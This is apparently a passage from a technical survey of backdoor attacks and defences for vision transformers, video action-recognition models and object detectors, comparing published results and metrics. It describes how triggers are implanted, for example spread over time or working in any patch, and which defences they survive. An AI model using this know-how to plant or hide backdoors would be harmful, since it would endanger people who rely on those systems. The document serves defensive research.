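To look for a cause, Wu and colleagues showed each network equal numbers of clean and triggered images and recorded which images activated each neuron most. In a layer that carries the backdoor, at least one neuron should respond mainly to triggered images. VGG19-BN had such neurons less consistently than the other two networks. It is the only one of the three without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these connections amplify the backdoor. Transformers also have residual connections, so they might behave more like PreAct-ResNet18 in this respect, but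 this analysis did not test that.

### One direction can hold the backdoor

The weak results on transformers could mean that a transformer's backdoor is hard to remove, or only that the usual methods fail to find it. Karayalçin and colleagues provide good evidence for the second explanation. They took pairs of images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in the model's activity at layer $l$:

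$$r^{l}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{t,i}^{l}-x_{i}^{l}\right)$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the activity for clean image $i$, $x_{t,i}^l$ is the activity for the same image with the trigger, and $n$ is the number of pairs. They then selected one layer's direction, scaled it to length 1 as $\hat r$, and removed it from every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

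After this change, these matrices cannot add anything along $\hat r$. The table gives averages for 33 BackdoorBench models whose ASR was at least 90% beforehand.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 51.4% |
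| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 56.4% |

Removing one direction lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Attack success rates fell below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100, which remained effective. Different patches contain different parts of Blended's trigger, so a single direction may describe it less well, but that doesn't explain why the method worked against Blended on CIFAR-10.

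This requires the trigger, so it is a diagnosis rather than a defence. It is comparable to the idealised repair that Min and colleagues ran on convolutional networks. Karayalçin and colleagues did not report testing whether the backdoor returns after further training.

With fixed triggers such as BadNets, adding the trigger direction to all tokens of a clean image produced the attacker's class even in the earliest layers. Adding it to the class token alone had little effect until later layers, where its influence rose sharply over two or three layers. So these models carried the trigger to the class token only in later layers, although attention could have done so at once. A detector that monitors the class token in early layers would probably miss the attack.

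The same pattern appeared with BadNets in two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S. Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a detector that needs only the model's weights and no data, but they claim success only against less visible triggers such as WaNet and BppAttack.

### Defences built on patches and attention

The two earliest transformer-specific defences date from 2022 and act at inference. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* that maps of the image regions behind a prediction highlighted the trigger in transformers but usually missed it in convolutional networks. Their defence classifies the image, finds the point that contributed most to the predicted class, covers it with a black square, and classifies the image again.

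They tested it on ImageNet against a clean-label attack whose poisoned images do not visibly contain the trigger. The results are averages over ten pairs of source and target classes, with ASR measured only on images from the source class. Overlap is the area shared by the trigger and the black square, divided by the total area they cover.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Overlap |
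|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 0.04 |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% | 0.47 |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% | 0.27 |
| CaiT | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% | 0.66 |

The last three models are transformers. Blocking clearly helped them, but it left an ASR of 14% to 31%, which would be a failure by the standard of most repairs in earlier sections. Subramanya and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal, which is fair for ViT-Base but not for CaiT, which lost 11 points. The ASR after blocking also varied with the classes involved. On ViT-Base it ranged from 6% to 30% over the ten pairs, each measured on the 50 validation images of one class.

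The defence often restores the correct classification as well. With it, ViT-Base classified 66% of triggered images correctly, up from 21.4%.

The black square in the main test was 30 pixels wide, the same as the trigger, whereas a real defender would have to guess the trigger's size. When Subramanya and colleagues varied the square's width from 10 to 70 pixels, 30 gave the lowest ASR, but nearly every width was better than no defence. Knowing the exact size therefore matters less than the assumption that the trigger is small, since no small square can cover a pattern like Blended.

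The defence doubles inference time because it classifies each image twice. Computing the map also requires gradients, so inference may take even longer. Blocking regions during training recovered some of the lost accuracy. On ViT-Base, it raised clean accuracy on the source classes after blocking from 73.2% to 76.4% and lowered the ASR from 16.4% to 12.6%. The later conference version, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor* (2024), also recommends blocking regions during training.

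*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that does not need to locate the trigger. It makes several copies of each input with random patches deleted (PatchDrop) and several with the patches in random order (PatchShuffle), then counts how often the prediction changes.

Deleting patches changes a transformer's prediction more often when a small local trigger determined that prediction. Shuffling patches changes the prediction less often when a trigger is spread over the whole image, because the trigger still works after the object becomes unrecognisable. The defender therefore rejects an input if its prediction changes unusually often under deletion or unusually rarely under shuffling. Fewer than 1,000 clean images are enough to set both thresholds. With $T$ trials of each kind, every input needs $2T+1$ classifications,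 or 21 if $T$ is 10.

The table gives the share of triggered images rejected under BadNets, followed by the share of clean images rejected by mistake. BiT is a large convolutional network.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 90.1% / 0.5% | 94.9% / 1.2% | 95.8% / 35.3% |
| DeiT | 91.9% / 3.8% | 93.6% / 2.3% | 95.8% / 35.3% |
| ResNet18 | 88.8% / 10.7% | 93.8% / 10.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% |
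| BiT | 90.0% / 12.3% | 93.9% / 7.1% | 98.6% / 57.4% |

Detection rates are almost the same for transformers and these two convolutional networks. Transformers raise fewer false alarms, but they still reject a third of the clean images on Tiny ImageNet. That figure is odd because Doan and colleagues say they set the thresholds at the 90th and 10th percentiles of clean images. Those thresholds should limit false alarms to about 20% if the test images resemble the ones used to set them.

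The gap between architectures was sometimes much larger against ReFool, an attack that spreads a faint reflection over the image. On Tiny ImageNet, the method detected 90.9% of triggered images with ViT and only 5.1% with BiT. But on CIFAR-10 it detected more with BiT (79.1%) than with DeiT (66.8%).

Doan and colleagues also used the method to filter a poisoned training set before retraining. The ASR of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 then fell to about 10% on ViT. The remaining 10% probably comes from images of the target class, which would make the defence a complete success. Clean accuracy was unchanged with ViT but fell by 4.5% with ResNet18, probably because the filter had discarded many clean training images.

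Karayalçin and colleagues say that the attention-based defences proposed for transformers work well only against patch triggers. Blocking fits this description, but the ReFool results suggest that PatchShuffle can detect at least one spread-out trigger.

In these main tests, neither defence faced an attacker who knew about it. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack against three transformer-specific defences. The attack's trigger works in any patch and attracts little unusual attention. With no defence, its ASR averages 99.13% over all patch positions. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as 2.79 times as robust to the three defences as earlier attacks. This doesn't show how high the ASR remains under those defences, since a rise from 10% to 28% and one from 35% to 98% would give about the same ratio.

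The low attention is a more likely reason for blocking to fail than the trigger's ability to work in any position, because blocking covers whatever the map highlights. Liu and colleagues stress that existing defences do not consider such triggers, but blocking searches the whole image and PatchDrop deletes patches at random, so position alone should not defeat either.

### Architecture or pretraining?

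Most of these comparisons change the starting weights as well as the architecture. Testers usually fine-tune transformers from weights pretrained on a large dataset, but they often train small convolutional networks from random weights.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* that pretraining can matter. They trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets twice, changing only the starting weights, which came from ImageNet in one run and were random in the other. In the pretrained network's feature space, the poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group, while in the other network they were mixed with clean images. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, but such a difference should affect activation clustering and other filters. A filter that works better on a pretrained transformer may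 therefore be benefiting from the pretraining.

Zhu and colleagues designed a defence, Trapping and Removing, for both starting points. Before training, it adds a short side branch from the input to the classifier. Early in training, this simple branch picks up the trigger faster than the main network. Extra loss terms then push the side branch and the main network to learn different things, and the defender discards the side branch at the end. Unlike Trap and Replace, this defence requires no clean data.

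The side branch's design depends on the architecture. In a convolutional network, the branch has one layer for each point where the main network halves the image's resolution. A standard vision transformer keeps the same number of tokens throughout, so Zhu and colleagues use a different design for transformers. They report that the method outperforms ten other defences against ten attacks, over four datasets and five architectures, but this overall result cannot show how much the architecture matters.

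In *PASTA*, Liu and colleagues found that a trigger trained in one position also worked in neighbouring patches of a transformer, whereas its success in a convolutional network depended on position. They attribute this to attention, but the two models differed in much more than architecture. The convolutional network had five layers and classified CIFAR-10 images 32 pixels wide, while the transformer was pretrained and classified ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide. BackdoorBench had also already found that a BadNets trigger can work in a different corner of a convolutional network's input, so the contrast is not absolute.

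Yang and colleagues' experiments have a milder version of the problem. They trained their own clean models and then added backdoors to them, but for the transformer they started from the official pretrained weights.

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels widens a 3-pixel trigger to 21 pixels, more than the 16-pixel width of a ViT-B/16 patch. Poisoning rates also vary between studies, from 0.05% in the main experiment by Subramanya and colleagues to up to 10% in BackdoorBench. Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final linear layer of each pretrained network, so their results may not apply to a model whose layers were all trained on poisoned data.

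Doan and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they pretrained all their models on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, before fine-tuning. With the same pretraining, transformers and the better convolutional networks have nearly the same BadNets detection rates, although the difference in false alarms remains. This suggests that architecture matters, but less than the uncontrolled comparisons imply.

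To separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, an experiment would train a transformer and a convolutional network, each from scratch and from pretrained weights. Suppose a repair leaves an ASR of 40% on the pretrained transformer and 10% on the convolutional network trained from scratch. If the pretrained convolutional network also ends up near 40%, the starting weights explain the gap. If it stays near 10% and the transformer trained from scratch ends up near 40%, the architecture explains the gap. Results in between would mean that both matter, or that pretraining affects the two architectures differently.

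ImageNet-1K would suit this test because DeiT can be trained on its 1.2 million images alone. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 would be a reasonable pair because they are similar in size, with roughly 22 and 25 million weights. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-18 differ much more, with about 86 and 11 million.

The tester should give both networks the same images at the same size, with the same trigger and poisoning rate, match attacks by their initial ASR, and tune each defence with equal effort. Adding ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses layer normalisation, would help to show whether a difference comes from attention or only from the lack of batch normalisation.

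## Video action recognition

In action recognition, a classifier identifies what a person in a video is doing, such as biking or applying eye make-up. Clean accuracy and ASR are calculated as they are for images, but the tester must first make several choices about frames, and these choices can change the ASR from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

### Sampling, cropping and where the trigger goes

A video usually has more frames than a network can process, so the tester samples a clip, often of 32 frames, and crops each frame to a square 224 pixels wide. Many testers take several clips and crops from each video and average the predictions.

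Frame sampling and cropping can both remove a trigger. Suppose a video has 300 frames, the attacker marks one frame near the middle, and the tester takes 32 consecutive frames from a random starting point. Of the 269 possible starting points, 32 include the marked frame, so the trigger reaches the network only about 12% of the time. Or suppose the frames are 340 pixels wide and the trigger is a small square in the top right corner. A central crop that cuts 58 columns from each side removes the trigger, so even a backdoor that always responds to its trigger would have an attack success rate near zero.

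Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Look, Listen, and Attack*, point out that an attacker who knows the system can avoid both steps by submitting a video of exactly 32 frames at the right size. Their main experiments assume something close to this, because they add the trigger to every frame after sampling the clip. Their ASRs are therefore for attacks whose trigger reaches the network intact, and could be lower on a system that samples clips from longer videos.

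ASR also depends on the number of marked frames. Hammoud and colleagues trained networks on clips with 1, 8, 16, 32 or a random number of marked frames, then tested each network with different numbers. Training with a single marked frame generally gave the highest ASR. The trigger can also be static, with the same pattern in every frame, or dynamic, with a pattern that changes between frames. Two ASRs for the same attack may not be comparable unless the benchmark fixes these choices and specifies whether it adds the trigger before or after sampling.

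### Why two early studies disagreed

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) reported what they believe was the first study of video backdoors. They found that a clean-label image attack, which BackdoorBench calls LC, hardly worked on video. They poisoned 30% of the target class and covered about 1% of each frame with the trigger. They also ran the attack on easier datasets to see which features of video made it less effective.

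| Dataset | Difficulty added to CIFAR-10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | More classes, with fewer examples each | 43.7% |
| VOC2012, 10 classes | Larger images | 25.2% |
| UCF-101, 10 classes | Video | 47.2% |
| UCF-101, all classes | All three | 1.1% |

UCF-101 contains 13,320 video clips of 101 actions. Moving to video reduced the ASR less than moving to larger images did, so the time dimension was not the main obstacle. This comparison is rough, because the datasets differ in other ways and the video tests used a different network, I3D, which is an image network with filters extended to cover several frames at once.

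Zhao and colleagues then computed a trigger that pushes a clean network towards the target class. With the same share of poisoned clips, it raised the ASR on UCF-101 from 1.1% to 82.2%. Across ten target classes, its ASR ranged from 70% to 91%, compared with 0% to 4% for the image attack.

Hammoud and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about image attacks. They poisoned 10% of the training clips and gave them false labels, even for SIG, which is normally a clean-label attack. They also tried natural triggers, which look like ordinary video faults. Besides UCF-101, they used HMDB-51, which has about 7,000 clips of 51 actions, and Kinetics-Sounds, whose actions can be recognised by sound. The table gives the ASR on I3D with static triggers.

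| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Blended | 99.3% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| SIG | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| WaNet | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Frame lag | 97.2% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Motion blur | 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

Clean accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the unpoisoned networks, which scored 94.0%, 69.6% and 81.4% on the three datasets. The attacks worked equally well on two other networks trained on UCF-101: SlowFast, which processes the clip at two frame rates, and TSM, an image network that passes some features between neighbouring frames. All six triggers tested on these networks had an ASR of at least 97.8%.

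Hammoud and colleagues say that dynamic triggers almost always improve both ASR and clean accuracy. Their figures support this only for ASR, which rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, while clean accuracy rose in five.

The labels probably explain most of the disagreement. A network has to learn the trigger when a biking clip is labelled "apply eye make-up", because nothing else in the clip predicts that label, but it can ignore the trigger when the clip really does show someone applying eye make-up. The studies also used very different amounts of poison. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30% of one class, which is only 0.3% of UCF-101, while Hammoud and colleagues poisoned about 33 times as much.

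Neither study separates the two causes, although a third gives a hint. In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the poisoning rate of a dirty-label attack on four networks. At 5%, the ASR was above 90% on two networks. At 1%, it was about 80% on one, and the other three hardly learned the backdoor. False labels are therefore not always enough to implant a backdoor at a low poisoning rate, and a clean-label attacker on UCF-101 cannot raise that rate much above 1%.

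A clean-label attack can also fail if it poisons too much of the target class. Zhao and colleagues got an ASR above 60% when they poisoned between 20% and 70% of the class, but nearly zero when they poisoned all of it, which left no clean target examples. The same shortage may have affected BackdoorBench's clean-label results on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate.

### Image defences on video clips

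Hammoud and colleagues applied three image defences to video that need little extra computation there: activation clustering, STRIP and pruning. Their version of activation clustering compares the suspect clips with clean test clips, so it needs some trusted data. These are the results on UCF-101.

| Trigger | Poisoned clips caught | Clean clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 34.2% | 15.2% |
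| FTrojan | 34.1% | 13.0% |
| BadNets | 33.8% | 14.3% |
| Frame lag | 0% | 13.1% |
| Motion blur | 0% | 12.8% |

FTrojan hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, where it is hard to see. Catching a third of the poisoned clips would not help much. In a training set of 10,000 clips with 1,000 poisoned by BadNets, the defender would discard about 340 poisoned clips and 1,280 clean ones. Of the remaining clips, 7.9% would still be poisoned, and the attack by Li and colleagues needed only 5% on two networks.

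This is also a strange test of activation clustering, which was designed to find a small contaminated group within a class. The 101 classes are of similar size, so at a poisoning rate of 10% the attacker gives the target label to about ten classes' worth of clips. The target class has only one class's worth of its own, so roughly nine in ten clips with that label are poisoned. Anyone who counted the clips per label would notice the attack without a defence.

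Filtering worked much better when poisoned clips were a minority of the target class. Zhao and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures on a class with 71 clean clips and 30 poisoned ones, and it removed 28 of the 30. They argue that their attack remains a threat because it still works with less than 1% of the data poisoned. But the original 30 clips were only 0.3% of the data, so this doesn't show that the attack would work with the two that were left. They do not report the ASR after retraining without the removed clips, which would have settled the question.

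Random sampling, cropping and rotation during training lowered the attack success rate from 82.2% to 56.3%. These augmentations can destroy the trigger in some of the poisoned clips.

STRIP distinguished clips with BadNets and FTrojan triggers from clean clips, but not clips with natural triggers. Hammoud and colleagues found that predictions for clips with natural triggers varied about as much as those for clean clips. This makes sense because STRIP depends on the trigger surviving when the defender overlays other clips. A bright patch usually survives, but a blurred clip no longer looks blurred once a sharp clip is laid over it.

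Pruning did worst. On Kinetics-Sounds, clean accuracy fell to chance level while the ASR stayed very high. The ASR at the end of that curve may overstate how well the backdoor survived, since a network that has lost its accuracy may put every clip in the target class, as some of NAD's networks probably did on ImageNet-1K. But pruning also failed to lower the ASR before accuracy collapsed, which this effect does not explain. Hammoud and colleagues describe no fine-tuning after the pruning, so they did not test the complete Fine-Pruning method.

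### Triggers spread over time

The triggers in those tests can be found either in single frames or, as with frame lag, from a visible fault. Li and colleagues spread their trigger over the whole clip. They convert the clip into frequencies across space and time, change some of them, and convert the result back to video. Each frame changes very slightly, and the full pattern exists only in the sequence. They expected this to defeat defences that look for a pattern in individual frames.

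With 20% of the training clips poisoned, the attack had an ASR of 85% to 100% on four convolutional networks and three datasets, including one of sign-language clips. When Li and colleagues added the trigger to 32 frames and then sampled only 16 of them, the ASR on one network was still 96.4%.

They tested several defences on SlowFast with UCF-101. The table gives the ASR after each one.

| Trigger | No defence | DBD | NAD | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse repair |
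|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over time | 97.9% | 97.3% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 97.9% |
| BadNets | 98.6% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 61.7% | 49.3% |
| Blended | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 92.9% | 84.9% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 22.9% |
| WaNet | 95.3% | 50.1% | 2.1% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| FTrojan | 83.4% | 68.7% | 1.2% | 8.0% | 0.7% |

Without a defence, clean accuracy was between 77% and 84%. DBD lowered it to between 22% and 47%. The other three defences reduced it by less than 7 points, except that NAD reduced it by 19 points with the Blended attack.

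Both the new trigger and Blended, which has one fixed pattern, survived every defence tested. After NAD, the ASR was higher with BadNets, Blended and SIG than with the new trigger, and after Fine-Pruning it was higher with Blended, SIG and WaNet. These repairs are mostly weak on SlowFast whatever the trigger. Spreading the trigger over time made a clear difference only against the Neural Cleanse repair.

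Even there, clean accuracy and ASR are the same after the repair as with no defence, most likely because the detection step found no trigger to unlearn.

DBD's poor results are weak evidence against the method, because Li and colleagues dropped the last of its three training stages to save computing time. They used five passes through the data to train most of the network to predict how far a video had been rotated, then five more to train the final layers. This short schedule could account for much of the lost accuracy.

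Activation clustering caught no poisoned clips for four of the six triggers. One of the four was BadNets, for which Hammoud and colleagues had caught a third of the poisoned clips. The poisoning rate may again be the cause. At 20%, about 95% of the clips with the target label are poisoned, but Li and colleagues treated the smaller cluster as the poisoned one.

They set STRIP's threshold to reject 15% of clean clips. It then caught over 93% of clips with BadNets, Blended or SIG triggers, but only about 25% of those with WaNet, FTrojan or the new trigger, which is not much better than rejecting clips at random. Hammoud and colleagues had found FTrojan detectable. The two teams used different networks, poisoning rates and possibly trigger strengths, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

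### The cost of trigger inversion

Trigger inversion has more to search on video than on images. For a colour image 224 pixels wide, the search has

$$224\times224\times3=150{,}528$$

unknown values. For a clip of 32 such frames, it has

$$32\times150{,}528=4{,}816{,}896$$

Hammoud and colleagues conclude from this that inversion on video takes a lot of compute and is hard to solve, and they did not run Neural Cleanse or I-BAU.

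The search is 32 times larger, but the calculation does not show that it is infeasible. Gradient descent adjusts all the unknowns together after one forward and backward pass through the network, so the computation per step depends mostly on the network. Training adjusts more values than this search does, since all three of the paper's networks are based on ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. Storing 4.8 million values at 32-bit precision takes only about 19 megabytes. A defender could also require the same patch in every frame, which would reduce the number of unknowns to 150,528 but might miss triggers that change over time.

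The number of classes is a more serious problem, because Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each one. If a search took an hour, testing each model trained on UCF-101, which has 101 classes, would take 101 hours.

Two teams have run inversion on video. Zhao and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to I3D on UCF-101 using a consumer graphics card, the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti. Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and two similar methods, PT-RED and TABOR, on SlowFast. To limit computation, they searched only the first 10 of the 101 classes and made sure these included the real target class.

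Each method computes an anomaly index, which measures how far the size of a class's reconstructed trigger is from the typical size. An index above 2 marks the class as a target. The table gives the index that Li and colleagues found for the real target class.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over time | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| BadNets | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Blended | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
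| SIG | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| WaNet | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 |
| FTrojan | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Inversion can work on video, as it exposed the image-style triggers in 14 of 15 tests. Li and colleagues count all 15, but TABOR's index for FTrojan is just under the threshold. The very large number of target-label clips is unlikely to explain this success by itself, because the model with the new trigger had the same imbalance and scored close to zero. There is no result for a clean model, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

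On the attacks designed for video, all three methods finished running, but they missed the trigger spread over time, and Neural Cleanse also missed the trigger that Zhao and colleagues had computed. Zhao and colleagues think their trigger affects the network much as an ordinary reconstructed patch does, so the target class does not stand out.

Li and colleagues could not run I-BAU, or Unicorn, which also searches for the transformation that the attacker used, because they required too much computation. They add that a defender who knew the trigger was in the frequencies would still face an infinite range of frequencies. That seems too strong. A clip's discrete transform has only as many components as the clip has values, so the range is large but finite.

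Their experiments also suggest that the defender doesn't need to find the exact frequencies. The backdoor often activated even when they changed different frequencies at test time than in training, especially lower ones. A rough reconstruction might therefore be enough to repair the model, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Inputs that the trigger does not reach

Video offers one protection that single images lack, a second source of information about the same event. Some action-recognition systems combine ordinary frames with optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves. Zhao and colleagues put their trigger in the frames and computed the flow from the poisoned frames. The ASR was 68.5% for the frame network, 15.2% for the flow network, and 54.7% when they averaged the two networks' outputs.

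Hammoud and colleagues did something similar with sound on Kinetics-Sounds. When only the video network had a backdoor, averaging its output with that of a clean audio network lowered the ASR from 97–100% to 63–75%. Training one classifier on the combined features of both networks left the ASR above 98%. They suggest that a customer could outsource the expensive video training, train the audio network in-house, and average the two. An ASR of 63% is still far too high to call this a defence. The audio network alone was right only 49% of the time, however, and a stronger clean network might lower the ASR further.

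### Work from 2025 and 2026

Few studies have followed up on defending action recognition. The main exception is Fisher Information guided Purification, a repair method tested on five tasks including video, which a later section covers. Abbasi and colleagues include video in their 2025 survey, but their example of a clean-label video attack is still the one from 2020, and they list the lack of benchmarks across tasks as a persistent gap.

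Other recent defences for video classifiers address adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that has no backdoor. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to clean these inputs. It describes existing video defences as resource-intensive and limited in performance even for that purpose.

There seems to be no published test of a defence on a backdoored action-recognition transformer. Li and colleagues put their backdoor into one such model, TimeSformer, and got an ASR of 97.8% with a clean accuracy of 93.2%, but they ran no defence on it. Results from convolutional models are a poor guide to how well defences would work on video transformers, given how much the same defences' performance changed on image transformers.

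The nearest evidence comes from segmentation, in which a model outlines an object through a video. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) reports tests of five defences on SAM2, a largely transformer-based model: fine-tuning, pruning, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and PGBD, which works on the network's internal activations. None substantially weakened the attack, even when fine-tuning used 10% of the original dataset as clean data. The paper does not try to fully adapt existing defences to segmentation, so better-adapted versions might be more effective.

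Attack research now also covers models that generate video. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes backdoors in world models for driving, which predict the next few moments of a scene so that another module can choose an action. A trigger in the observed frames corrupts the predicted frames, so ASR needs a new definition.

*BadAction* (2026) covers interactive video generators, in which a user's actions steer the scene and can serve as the trigger. It tests two detectors designed for diffusion models on 100 backdoored and 100 clean samples. At a stated false-alarm rate of 5%, T2IShield detected 50% of the backdoored samples and UFID detected 18%. However, T2IShield's precision of 98% implies only about one false alarm among the 100 clean samples, so a looser threshold might have detected more backdoored ones.

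## Object detection

Unlike a video classifier, which assigns one label to each clip, an object detector returns a list of boxes. A tester therefore has to decide which changes to that list count as a successful attack, and this decision can change the ASR by tens of percentage points.

### From candidate boxes to a list of objects

A detector first generates many candidate boxes, each with coordinates and a score for every class. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 17,100 for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The detector drops boxes whose confidence is below a cut-off, then removes duplicates, usually by keeping the most confident box and deleting other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily. For a street scene, the final list might contain a car at 0.92, a person at 0.81 and a stop sign at 0.64.

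Faster R-CNN works in two stages. One module proposes regions that may contain an object, and another classifies each region. YOLOv5 and FCOS are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes together, while DETR and DINO use transformers. All five work on ordinary images. The next section covers detectors for laser scans.

Most of the defences described so far assume one label per input. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that makes the model assign every image to one class, but a picture with ten objects has no single class. If the attack makes objects disappear, there is no target class. If it turns one class into another, a detector with 80 classes has 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible pairs to search. STRIP measures how much one prediction varies, whereas a detector's boxes can change in number, position and class. Abbasi and colleagues likewise warn that defences for whole-image classification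 do not automatically work for detectors.

Fine-tuning works on detectors without modification because it needs only a loss to minimise. But a detector's loss sums errors over all the candidate boxes, most of which cover background, so the boxes around a triggered object may have little influence on the repair.

### What the attacker may want

BadDet, the 2022 work that introduced backdoor attacks on detectors, defines four goals.

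| Goal | Effect of the trigger | Name in BadDet |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | The triggered object gets the attacker's class | Region misclassification |
| Disappearance | The triggered object gets no box | Object disappearance |
| Invention | A box of the attacker's class appears where there is no such object | Object generation |
| Scene-wide misclassification | Every object in the picture gets the attacker's class | Global misclassification |

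Detector Collapse, an attack from 2024, also affects the whole scene. One version makes the detector miss objects, and the other fills the image with false boxes. Researchers have also used triggers other than printed patches, such as a T-shirt, a basketball, and a person and an umbrella appearing together.

Zhang and colleagues reduce all these goals to two events, the loss of a correct box and the appearance of a wrong one. Misclassification requires both, so an attack can partly succeed by causing only one.

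### mAP and a success rate for each goal

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the ground-truth box of an object not already matched to another prediction.

To calculate average precision for one class, the tester sorts the predicted boxes for that class by confidence and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose the test set has two dogs and the detector returns three dog boxes: a correct one at 0.9, a wrong one at 0.6 and a correct one at 0.5. Precision is 1 when the detector has found the first dog and 2/3 when it has found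 both, so average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. Many papers also average it over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

The ASR needs a separate definition for each goal. Take $N$ triggered objects with correct classes $y_i$, none of which already belongs to the target class $t$. Let $B_i$ be the set of final boxes that overlap object $i$ with an IoU of at least 0.5. Then

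$$\text{ASR}_{\text{misclassified}}=\frac{\#\{i:\text{some box in }B_i\text{ has class }t\}}{N}$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{vanished}}=\frac{\#\{i:\text{no box in }B_i\text{ has class }y_i\}}{N}$$

When an attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there, the ASR is the share of triggered images in which a box of class $t$ appears at the intended place. For a scene-wide attack, a tester can count every object in the image, whether or not it carries the trigger, but some papers report only the drop in mAP on triggered images.

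All of these metrics depend on the confidence cut-off, below which the detector drops a box. A triggered stop sign counts as vanished if no correct box remains. Suppose that, of 100 triggered signs, 20 have a correct box above 0.5, 50 have one between 0.3 and 0.5, and 30 have none above 0.3. The disappearance ASR is then 80% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 30% at a cut-off of 0.3, for the same detector and images. Raising the cut-off lowers the misclassification ASR, however, because it also removes boxes of the attacker's class.

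Whether an object counts as found also depends on box overlap. Suppose an object is 100 pixels square and the detector's box is the right size but 30 pixels too far to the right. The IoU is 7,000 / 13,000, or 0.54, and the object counts as found. At 40 pixels, the IoU is 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43, and the object counts as vanished, although a correctly labelled box still covers most of it.

A detector can return both the attacker's class and the correct one for the same object, because duplicate removal often works within each class. The misclassification ASR counts this as a full success. A car that also receives a "stop sign" box, or a stop sign that keeps its correct box alongside the attacker's, needs a closer look before anyone calls the attack dangerous.

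Every detector misses some objects even without a trigger. If a clean detector misses 15% of the signs, a perfect repair still leaves a disappearance attack success rate (ASR) of about 15%. Testers can avoid this by counting only objects the detector finds without the trigger.

### BadDet+ and the criticism of earlier tests

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) re-tested earlier attacks with stricter scores. They added a true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects for which the detector still returns a box of the correct class. They also built their own attack, BadDet+, in which the attacker controls training and penalises confident correct predictions on triggered objects. The table gives results for misclassification on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 classes.

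| Detector | BadDet ASR | BadDet TDR | BadDet+ ASR | BadDet+ TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 1.5% |

Under the BadDet attack, FCOS gave at least 75% of the triggered objects both the wrong label and the right one. The attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5% does not show this.

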